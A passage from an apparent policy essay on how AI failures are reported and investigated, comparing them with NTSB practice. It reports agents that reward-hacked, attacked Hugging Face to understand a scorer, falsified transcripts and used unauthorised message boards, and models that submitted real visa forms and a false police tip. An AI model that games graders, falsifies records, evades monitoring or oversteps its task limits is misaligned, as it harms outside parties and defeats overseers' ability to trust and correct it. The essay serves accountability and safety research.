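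On their second visit, the investigators measured how much of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the agent responsible for only three of those. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

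The problem was that OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion itself, which could easily miss agents that had helped in other ways. For the third visit, it used a simpler search meant to find every agent that had used the main message board. The investigators repeated their test on the larger set. They traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and identified a likely author for six more.

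Knowing who had written and read each message changed the investigators' account of events. They learned that "PHASEONE", a label in the messages, was the name of an agent, usually one that had given hundreds of assignments to others. They had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They also discovered on this visit that agents had falsified parts of the transcripts. One of their earlier searches for deception had missed this.

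### Weaknesses in the evidence

Wijk and colleagues estimate that even the final data covered a little over 90 percent of the activity on the main message board, and the agents had also communicated elsewhere. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent. The falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

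The investigators also worried that agents might have altered the message board. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the system that stored it. The investigators think important changes to the messages are unlikely, but they could not be certain. The helicopter's flight recorder in the Potomac case also had gaps, but nothing on board was trying to change what it had recorded.

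The second weakness was the analysis. The transcripts contained about as much text as 10,000 novels, according to Semafor, and three people had six days on site to study them. The three gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public. Sol had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack.

These AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, more than the investigators could properly check. They ran twelve searches of the whole set of transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, and for three of these the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis. The investigators did catch some errors. One analyst had left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another had reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

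The analysts were also too lenient toward the agents they studied. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, but the analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analyst to review the case, it replied that the first may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved it.

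The investigators did not notice Sol lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Using another company's model would have reduced the risk of the analyst siding with copies of itself, though OpenAI might have objected to sending confidential transcripts to a competitor. The number of messages came mostly from simple text searches, so it depends less on Sol's judgement than the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, which required Sol to recognise deception.

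The third weakness was that METR needs good relations with AI companies to do its work. The investigators wrote in a footnote that they knew their report "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot tell which passages would have been harsher without this concern.

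### OpenAI's account of the same events

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is shorter than the outside report (37 pages to 91), but it covers a longer period and more subjects. It is the better source on the warnings that came before the attack.

Agents first left a message for one another on 12 May, when one needed a file missing from its training task. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an internal system as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

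A week later, the agents' heavy use of that system made it crash. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it and let the tests resume on 7 July, and the agents were exchanging messages again the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered. The company concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

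As with the Washington helicopter route, the warning signs were scattered. The NTSB could ask the FAA why nobody had put them together, but OpenAI's agreement with the outside investigators ruled out any assessment of its safeguards. The investigators did not examine why staff let the June test continue or who else knew about it. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its own processes.

OpenAI also covers the training causes that it had excluded from the outside investigation. It reviewed old training runs and found that the model had sometimes earned rewards for cheating. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software got access to the hidden original, copied it and was rewarded. Cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems both became more common during training. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messages grew out of legitimate training in which agents worked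 together through an official tool.

These explanations are plausible, but the METR and Redwood investigators did not check them. They also did not check OpenAI's claims that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, and that the settings it uses in its products can make such behaviour over 100 times less likely. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers and did not publish a report alongside the other two.

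The two reports disagree in places. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. The outside account is more convincing because it explains why agents that could already generate the answers kept going. The difference also matters for prevention, since hiding the solutions better would not stop an agent that is trying to deceive whoever marks its work.

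The two reports also disagree about the falsified records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The outside investigators found falsified entries in 96 of the transcripts OpenAI had given them. OpenAI may mean a different set of logs, but neither report explains the difference. OpenAI had read the investigators' drafts, but they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. A shared factual record, like the NTSB's docket, might have settled the point.

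Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents, and that its report lacked the alarming agent messages its staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) was disappointed by how little OpenAI said about its decisions and safety culture, and found the outside report far more revealing.

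### Was the investigation independent?

Critics argued that the investigation was not independent. OpenAI had set the dates, supplied the data and computing power, and kept the power to cut the text. It could also choose not to invite outside investigators next time. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected the idea that trade secrets justify such limits. She said that makers of nuclear and aircraft systems also care about their intellectual property, yet outsiders still get access to those systems.

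Later events strengthened the objection to the narrow scope. In early September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about a hijacked German wiki, another case involving the company's agents (Fortune, 2026). Two members of Congress had already asked OpenAI whether it knew of cases similar to the Hugging Face incident, and one of them said the company had refused to answer. Later that month OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026).

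One of the most useful questions in July was whether the Hugging Face incident was part of a pattern, but the agreement excluded that question. The investigators hinted at the answer in a footnote, where they reported that several people at OpenAI had told them the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May.

The investigators argue that limited early access was worth having. They were at OpenAI while it was still working out what had happened, so their questions could influence which data it collected. They praised its staff for answering openly during a busy period and called the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI did not have to let them in or, as Platformer noted, make so much detail public. Writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described the attack as a major warning shot that might be the last. If she is right,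 it made sense to accept poor terms in July rather than hold out for better ones.

Their argument is strongest on the facts of the attack. Without the outside investigators, the public would have had only OpenAI's explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and would not have known that some of the transcripts were false. But even these findings depended on OpenAI's voluntary cooperation. OpenAI refused the request for fuller data on 3 August, then agreed to it nine days later. If it had not, the investigators would have had to publish an account based on about 30 percent of the activity, because they had no power to demand the rest.

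## Which AI failures should be reported and investigated

Air crashes are hard to miss, and the NTSB seldom has to decide whether one deserves its attention, but an AI failure can go unnoticed for months. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, discovered that an early version of one model had broken into an outside organisation's computer system in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company missed it. In July Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three break-ins, but the search overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the omission only while gathering files to share with METR. After finding this fourth break-in, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, Claude reviewed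 those, and the search found no other case of similar severity.

Harm from a chatbot may leave none of the technical traces, such as web addresses, that a company can search for after a break-in. If a chatbot gradually encourages someone to stop taking their medication, each message may look harmless, and the developer cannot see the person fall ill. If a new version of a model gives slightly worse medical advice to millions of people, no single conversation will show the decline.

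Public databases can record an AI failure only after someone else has noticed it. Aviation records close calls as well as accidents. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, gives the example of a cockpit fire, which counts as an incident if the crew quickly puts it out and as an accident if it burns them. The AI Incident Database relies mostly on press reports, and close calls seldom make the news. By 2024 it held more than 2,000 reports of AI harms but did not track near misses, according to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024).

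### What developers must report

Because developers hold most of the evidence, several governments have passed laws requiring them to report some failures. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The governor had rejected a stricter bill from its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, and *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) describes the new law as a retreat from direct regulation to transparency and reporting. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for those reports.

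| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; loss of control that causes death or injury; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
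| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, on a definition close to California's | 72 hours |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Death or serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |

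California sets a high threshold for catastrophe, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. Illinois has since passed a similar law. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that three state laws, including these two, require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation should follow. Illinois does require an annual independent audit, but the auditor checks a company's practices rather than investigating a particular failure.

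The state laws also cover only frontier developers, which train models with very large amounts of computing power. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that this leaves out a growing part of the risk. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a worm (a program that spreads itself) that adapts as it moves between devices. When a model runs on someone's own computer, its developer may never see the transcript, so reports would have to come from deployers, victims or security researchers.

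### Why the Hugging Face attack did not qualify

The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was the first serious test of California's law. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. It had injured nobody, so the categories that require death or injury did not apply, and it fell far short of a catastrophe.

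Deception was the remaining ground for requiring a report. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to produce it, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and many of the agents were trying to fool a scorer. Whether their behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe is a matter of judgement, but there was at least an argument for requiring a report. Snow also spoke five days before the outside investigators began the visit on which they discovered that agents had falsified records, so the state had reached its view before anyone outside OpenAI knew about some of the most relevant evidence.

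Lawmakers chose the narrow threshold when they weakened a provision on hacking so that developers need to report it only when it causes physical harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. New York's bill at the time also covered hacking that could have caused serious harm. A spokesperson for the California emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable, since the office would learn little from reports of every stolen password. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the general approach on the grounds that mandated transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

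But SB 53 does badly by its own standard. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks so that policymakers respond neither too early nor too late. The Hugging Face attack was one of the most informative failures of the year, yet the public learned the details only because OpenAI chose to publish them and give outsiders access. California's attorney general has announced an investigation, but a law enforcement inquiry has a different purpose from a safety board investigation.

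OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. In aviation, that step starts an investigation. But the EU rules do not require an independent investigation, or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The code of practice does call for a root-cause analysis, but the developer writes it and can remain the only investigator.

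### What counts as losing control

In October 2026, a week after the White House's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, the national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) published guidance with a much lower threshold for reporting. The last three of the ten practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) cover reporting: coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly. All ten are voluntary, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026).

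The agencies use the administration's term "super intelligence" for what most people call AI. They say a control incident happens when one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator imposed to limit the task or keep it under human oversight. The limits can be implicit, and an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

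The Hugging Face attack easily meets this definition. Around 26 May, OpenAI staff saw that an agent had got internet access that the company had not allowed, and this most likely meets the definition too. If the guidance had existed then and OpenAI had followed it, the company would have had something to report more than six weeks before the break-in.

An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. This excludes prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. It also excludes models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has planted. The agencies contrast control incidents, which originate with the AI system, with ordinary cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system. An incident can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without anyone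 telling it to.

The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. If a thief uses a hidden instruction to trick an agent into sending money, the developer needs to block such instructions and the police need to find the thief. If nobody told the agent to send the money, the cause must be in its training, task or setup.

The distinction works less well as a test for opening an investigation, because investigators may not know at first whether an attacker was involved. Hugging Face did not know who was behind the break-in when it announced the incident. An agent that obeys instructions from any web page also has a weakness worth investigating, even when an attacker supplied the instructions. A board could use the distinction to classify its findings, but should not refuse a case because of it.

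Chatbot harms mostly fall outside the federal definition. For example, a chatbot that talks someone out of taking their medication has probably not broken through any control. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) would include this case because it defines an incident as an event that caused real-world harm, or could have but did not. But that definition depends on judging what might have happened, which is difficult when an agent leaves its test environment and does little outside it. A reporting rule therefore needs one test for harm to people and another for crossing an operator's limits, and should apply when either is met.

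### When a failure happened, and when anyone knew

Two cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026 show why deadlines alone achieve little. In the first, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real application on the State Department's website and submitted that instead (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed one incomplete application in May and nineteen in August, and the department had processed none of them when the problem was discovered, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026).

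The second case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders, and submitted a tip as if it might know something about one of them. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam.

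| Event | Occurred | Detected by Anthropic | Those affected notified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | By 9 September 2026 |
| Visa applications | May and August 2026 | By 9 October 2026 | By 9 October 2026 |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | Late September 2026 | 7 October 2026 |

The authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the false tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The full delay was 81 days, but Anthropic did not know about the tip for most of that time, and it told the police within about two weeks of finding it. California's 15-day limit runs from discovery, so Anthropic could probably have met it if the law had covered the case. A 72-hour limit would have shortened the delay by about a week.

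If Anthropic had searched harder and caught the visa application in May, it might have prevented the nineteen in August. A reporting law could require developers to search their transcripts at regular intervals, and to state in each report how they found the incident and what they had searched. Without such a requirement, a reporting deadline that starts at discovery favors companies that do not search.

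The date of detection can be disputed. The Office of Rep. Casar in the US Congress asked Anthropic for a second time whether anyone there or at Irregular had seen unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July, including unexpected network traffic. OpenAI had a security alert about its agents on 27 June, more than three weeks before it connected those agents with the attack on Hugging Face. Companies should therefore report both when the first warning arrived and when someone understood it. An investigator would often learn most about how the company works from the delay between the two.

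In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judges that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. That seems fair. Anthropic also published the cases without a law requiring it to and, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Still, the company under scrutiny decided how serious the cases were.

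### Seven proposals from GovAI

GovAI's brief on incident reporting, which Zaheed Kara wrote in September 2026 in response to the summer's incidents, makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

- Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
- Include incidents during training, evaluation and a company's internal use of its models.
- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
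- Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent took an action.
- Specify what data developers must preserve.
- Try out safe harbour arrangements to encourage early and candid reports.
- Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second and third would have made the most difference in the Hugging Face case. Together they would have required OpenAI to report the attack and accept an outside investigation. Instead, OpenAI negotiated the terms of one. The fourth addresses a smaller problem. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July without knowing who operated them. If their traffic had identified the operator, OpenAI could have started its own inquiry a week earlier.

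Mandatory reporting of near misses is harder to get right. An agent that tries to access a restricted system, is blocked and gives up has arguably had a near miss, and an agent working on a difficult task may do this many times a day. If developers had to file a formal report each time, they would either swamp the authorities or define "near miss" so narrowly that it covered almost nothing. They could instead send regular counts of near misses by type, with full details of a few. This would still help show which safeguards are under strain before one fails, which is why near misses are valuable.

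### More failures than anyone could investigate

A board that received good reports would soon have too many. Suppose, to take invented figures, that people have a billion conversations a day with AI models and that one in ten million involves a serious failure:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 100 serious failures a day

That comes to 36,500 a year. The NTSB takes on about 1,300 new accidents a year, and its members adopted about 20 reports a year between 2016 and 2020. An AI board with the same capacity could open a file on one failure in 28 and publish a full report on about one in 1,800. Even if failures were a tenth as common, the board would face nearly three times as many cases as the NTSB takes on.

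Finding the failures would also be a problem. Suppose an automated monitor caught all 100 each day but wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 10,000. It would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day, or 1,000 for every real failure. Someone would have to separate the real failures from the false alarms before the board could choose which to investigate.

Some failures would also be visible only in the totals. If an update to a model doubled the number of serious failures from 100 a day to 200, anyone with a complete count would notice at once, because the count would normally vary by only about 10 by chance. But if only one failure in a hundred were reported, the count would go from one a day to two, and it might take a couple of weeks to be confident that anything had changed. An investigator who read the cases one at a time might never notice, because the extra cases would look like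 the rest. So a board would need statisticians to watch the counts as well as investigators to study individual cases.

### Choosing which cases to investigate

A board could select cases by how much harm they did, how new the failure is, how often it recurs, or how much investigators are likely to learn. These criteria can give very different results for cases such as the false police tip and a hypothetical one in which a man with a psychiatric illness talks to a chatbot every night for three months. The chatbot increasingly agrees with his belief that his medication is poison, and he stops taking it and is hospitalized.

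| Selection rule | Invented chatbot case | False police tip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | Investigate, because he was seriously harmed | Decline, because the tip never reached detectives |
| Novelty | Decline if the board has already studied similar cases | Investigate the first such case, but not the tenth |
| Recurrence | Investigate if someone connects it with similar complaints | Investigate, because other Claude cases show the same tendency |
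| What can be learned | Uncertain, because his illness and care also played a part | Promising, because the task was short and one company controlled the test |

Choosing cases by severity is the easiest rule to defend in public, and a board that ignored deaths would soon lose support. But a board that used only this rule would pass over most of the agent incidents of 2026, including the Hugging Face attack, because they injured nobody. It could instead consider how bad the outcome might have been, though developers and investigators would then argue about events that never happened.

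Choosing cases for their novelty would favour agents, which still fail in new ways. It would probably neglect chatbot harms once they became familiar, even if they still hurt more people than agents did. A board should be wary of dropping a subject because it has already reported on it. If the same failure keeps happening, either the first explanation was wrong or nobody acted on it, and both are good reasons to investigate again.

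To judge whether a failure has recurred, a board has to recognise when two failures are of the same kind, which is hard to tell from how they look. A failure involving a visa form looks little like one involving a murder tip, but Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in its October report to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. The airline in Haunschild and Sullivan's study learned from two dissimilar accidents once it saw that everyone involved had been in a hurry. Haunschild and Sullivan also found that airlines learned more from varied causes, which is a reason to choose cases that differ from one another, though nobody has tested whether the finding holds for AI developers.

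The potential for learning is probably the best single guide to which failures to investigate, because a board's purpose is to prevent future failures. This criterion favours cases with good records and an organisation that can make the necessary change. Developers who keep poor records could therefore escape investigation because their failures are hard to study. A board could counter this by treating missing evidence as a reason to investigate.

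No single rule is enough, so a sensible arrangement would combine automatic triggers with discretion. The board would have to open at least a preliminary inquiry when there was good reason to think that a model had contributed to a death, or when an agent got into an outside organisation's systems without permission. Nobody, including the government, could waive this requirement. The Cyber Safety Review Board never examined the SolarWinds attack, although the president had told it to start there. As at the NTSB, most inquiries could end in a short report approved by a senior official, and the board would choose a few for full investigation. The Hugging Face attack would trigger an inquiry automatically, while the board would decide whether to open one into the police tip or the man in hospital.

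The board should also investigate a small number of cases chosen at random from all the reports it receives. These would show what ordinary failures look like and how many important ones the other selection rules miss. They could also help show whether investigations make AI safer, a question transport boards have never settled about their own work. If the board chose at random among similar kinds of failure, it could compare how often the investigated and uninvestigated kinds recurred. The comparison would be rough, because a developer that retrains a model after one investigation may fix other faults at the same time.

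## Keeping investigators independent

A board that chooses the right failures to investigate still needs the freedom to report what it finds. An investigator can have that freedom in one respect and lack it in another. The researchers who studied the attack on Hugging Face took no payment from OpenAI, for example, but OpenAI decided which dates they could examine. It is more useful to break independence into six narrower questions, each of which an outsider can check:

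- Who appoints the investigators, and who can remove them?
- Who pays for the work?
- Who decides what they investigate?
- Who controls their access to evidence?
- Who can edit the report or block it?
- Where did they work before, and where may they work next?

The NTSB's five members serve five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same political party, and at least three must have technical qualifications. Congress provides the budget, so no airline or manufacturer can cut it. The board decides how far to take each investigation and has a legal right to evidence. Companies can check the facts and submit their own conclusions, but they cannot remove anything from the report.

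Federal law lets the NTSB publish a company's trade secret to protect health and safety, even if the company objects. The board must first notify the company and hear its objections, unless the delay would be dangerous. It may also give the information to a congressional committee that asks for it.

Transport accident boards are less strict about their members' careers. Michael Graham, the NTSB vice chairman who announced his retirement in August 2026, had come from the aircraft maker Textron Aviation (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*). John DeLeeuw, who joined the board in March, had been a safety executive at American Airlines. Like other federal employees, members may not decide matters in which they have a financial interest, and after they leave, they may not represent a company before the government on a case they handled. But they can take a job in the industry, which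 gives members who hope for one a reason to go easy on future employers.

### Why manufacturers join the investigation

The party system deliberately brings companies with a stake in the outcome into the investigation. A manufacturer has the drawings, the test results and the engineers who remember why they chose one design over another. The NTSB is too small to keep an expert on each type of aircraft. It also gets answers faster when the person who designed a valve is at the crash site.

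Several rules limit the companies' role. Companies may not send lawyers or insurers as their representatives, and they take no part in the board's analysis. The board can also exclude them. In 2018 it removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash in California because the company had published information about the case without approval. (Tesla said it had already withdrawn.) In 2024 the board stopped sharing information with Boeing about a panel that had blown out of an Alaska Airlines jet, after the company discussed unpublished details with reporters.

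These rules do not help much if a company fails to hand over something the board does not know exists. On 17 July 1996, TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded minutes after leaving New York for Paris, killing all 230 people on board. The NTSB eventually concluded that fuel vapour in the centre tank had ignited, most likely because of a short circuit. Air-conditioning units beneath the tank had heated it, so investigators wanted to know what Boeing knew about hot fuel tanks.

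Boeing had studied the heating of that tank in 1980, for the US Air Force's version of the 747. The investigators did not get the study until 1999, almost three years after the crash. Boeing said its military side had done the work and its commercial side had not known about it. Even if that is true, the investigators had depended on the company to search its own files. AI companies have also missed records in their own searches without any sign of bad faith, as when Anthropic overlooked a set of transcripts while looking for break-ins by its models.

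The NTSB had by then asked the research organisation RAND to review its methods. In *Safety in the Skies* (2000), RAND concluded that the parties had knowledge the board could not get elsewhere, but that the companies most likely to join an investigation were the most likely to be sued over the accident. It warned that this conflict of interest could compromise an investigation, or at least appear to, and that the danger grew with the sums at stake in court. RAND advised the board to add experts with no stake in the outcome, from universities, government laboratories and other agencies, so that it could check what the parties told it, but did not recommend abolishing the party system.

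That advice suits AI well. Only OpenAI can explain how it trained the model that attacked Hugging Face, but other people know enough about training to notice when an explanation is incomplete. The relationship between investigator and company is harder to copy. The NTSB invites the manufacturer into its investigation and can remove it, whereas in the AI investigations of 2026 the developer invited the investigators.

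### Independence from the government

The NTSB is no longer part of the Department of Transportation, but the White House still removed board members Alvin Brown in May 2025 and Todd Inman in March 2026. The NTSB (2026) announced that Graham, another member, would retire on 2 October, and did not explain the timing. Ryan reports that his departure would leave three members unless someone else joined before then. The board legally needs at least three members to use its powers, so one more vacancy would prevent it from adopting reports.

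Under the law, the president may remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress could limit removals in this way at the Federal Trade Commission. The court has since become much less willing to accept such limits. In May 2025 it let President Trump keep two dismissed members of labour and civil service boards out of their jobs while they challenged their removal. In December 2025 it heard arguments in *Trump v. Slaughter* on whether to overrule the 1935 decision. Congress would be unwise to make an AI board's independence depend on such a clause.

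Removing a member does not necessarily make a board timid. Brown lost his seat during the Potomac investigation, and the remaining members still put the FAA's failures first in their statement of probable cause. But a member can soften a finding without outsiders noticing, and one strong report does not rule that out. The public docket offers some protection because outsiders can compare the evidence with the conclusions, so a government that wanted to protect its own agency would have to suppress the facts as well as replace the members.

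India's investigators have less formal independence. The country's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau belongs to the Ministry of Civil Aviation, which also oversees the aviation regulator. The bureau is investigating the crash of Air India flight 171, which killed 260 people in June 2025. The New Indian Express's *International aviation watchdog highly critical of AAIB* (2026) reports a complaint by the Foundation for Aviation Safety, a campaign group led by Ed Pierson. The group says it sent the bureau about 100 unpublished documents on electrical and computer faults in the aircraft, and that the bureau did not acknowledge them in its preliminary or interim report.

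This complaint comes from one group, and it does not show that the ministry interfered. Investigators often keep evidence private until they finish, and they may have read the documents and found them irrelevant. But the bureau's position inside the ministry makes its silence harder to interpret. Some readers will doubt a final report that clears the regulator, even if it is right.

In AI, a public body has already had to examine its own conduct. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI reported this on 4 August and published a further report in October, on the same day as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026),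 which calls the institute's report independent.

AISI was independent of Anthropic but not of the test, because it had chosen to connect the model to the internet. This was its standard practice at the time, but it has since stopped. Anthropic had an equally obvious interest in how readers judged the model. Publishing two accounts helps because each organisation has a reason to notice what the other leaves out, but both might underplay a mistake they shared.

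### What Anthropic agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access. On 15 October the company announced that it had begun doing this with METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices.

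The new terms go further than earlier ones in two ways. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. METR can also tell readers when Anthropic has removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. It explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

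METR published three pieces of work on Anthropic within three weeks, under different terms:

| METR's work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review of Anthropic's assessment of misaligned models, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact any part or veto publication | No redactions; minor changes after its comments |
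| Assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, 5 November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redact any non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | The model and some information from Anthropic | Review and edit the text | METR approved the final version |

The first row comes from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They took on this review before the October announcement and did not have the new level of access. The third row comes from METR (2026), which did that work without payment.

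The terms that looked worst on paper led to no redactions, while better access led to a great many. An investigator who has read only one document knows little that would need redacting, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of independence. It matters more who decides what must be redacted and whether the investigator can describe what was removed.

### What METR could and could not publish

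METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the November assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 140 working days, compared with the 18 that the three outside researchers spent on site at OpenAI.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. One calculation used Anthropic's own index of model ability and gave 1.9, which fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

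Readers cannot properly check how METR reached these conclusions. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

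Secrecy does more damage when the evidence is ambiguous. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Another expert might have read the same data differently, but readers have to take METR's word for it.

Still, METR's access gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two described as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

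METR also disagreed with Anthropic about what this meant. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator that could publish only what Anthropic liked would probably not have written that.

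METR's study was a risk assessment rather than an incident investigation, so its redactions may not be typical. METR was studying how quickly Anthropic improves its models, which competitors would like to know. An investigator of the false police tip in Philadelphia could explain a great deal without revealing such information. But the conflict between disclosure and confidentiality would return if the cause lay in training, as it may have at OpenAI.

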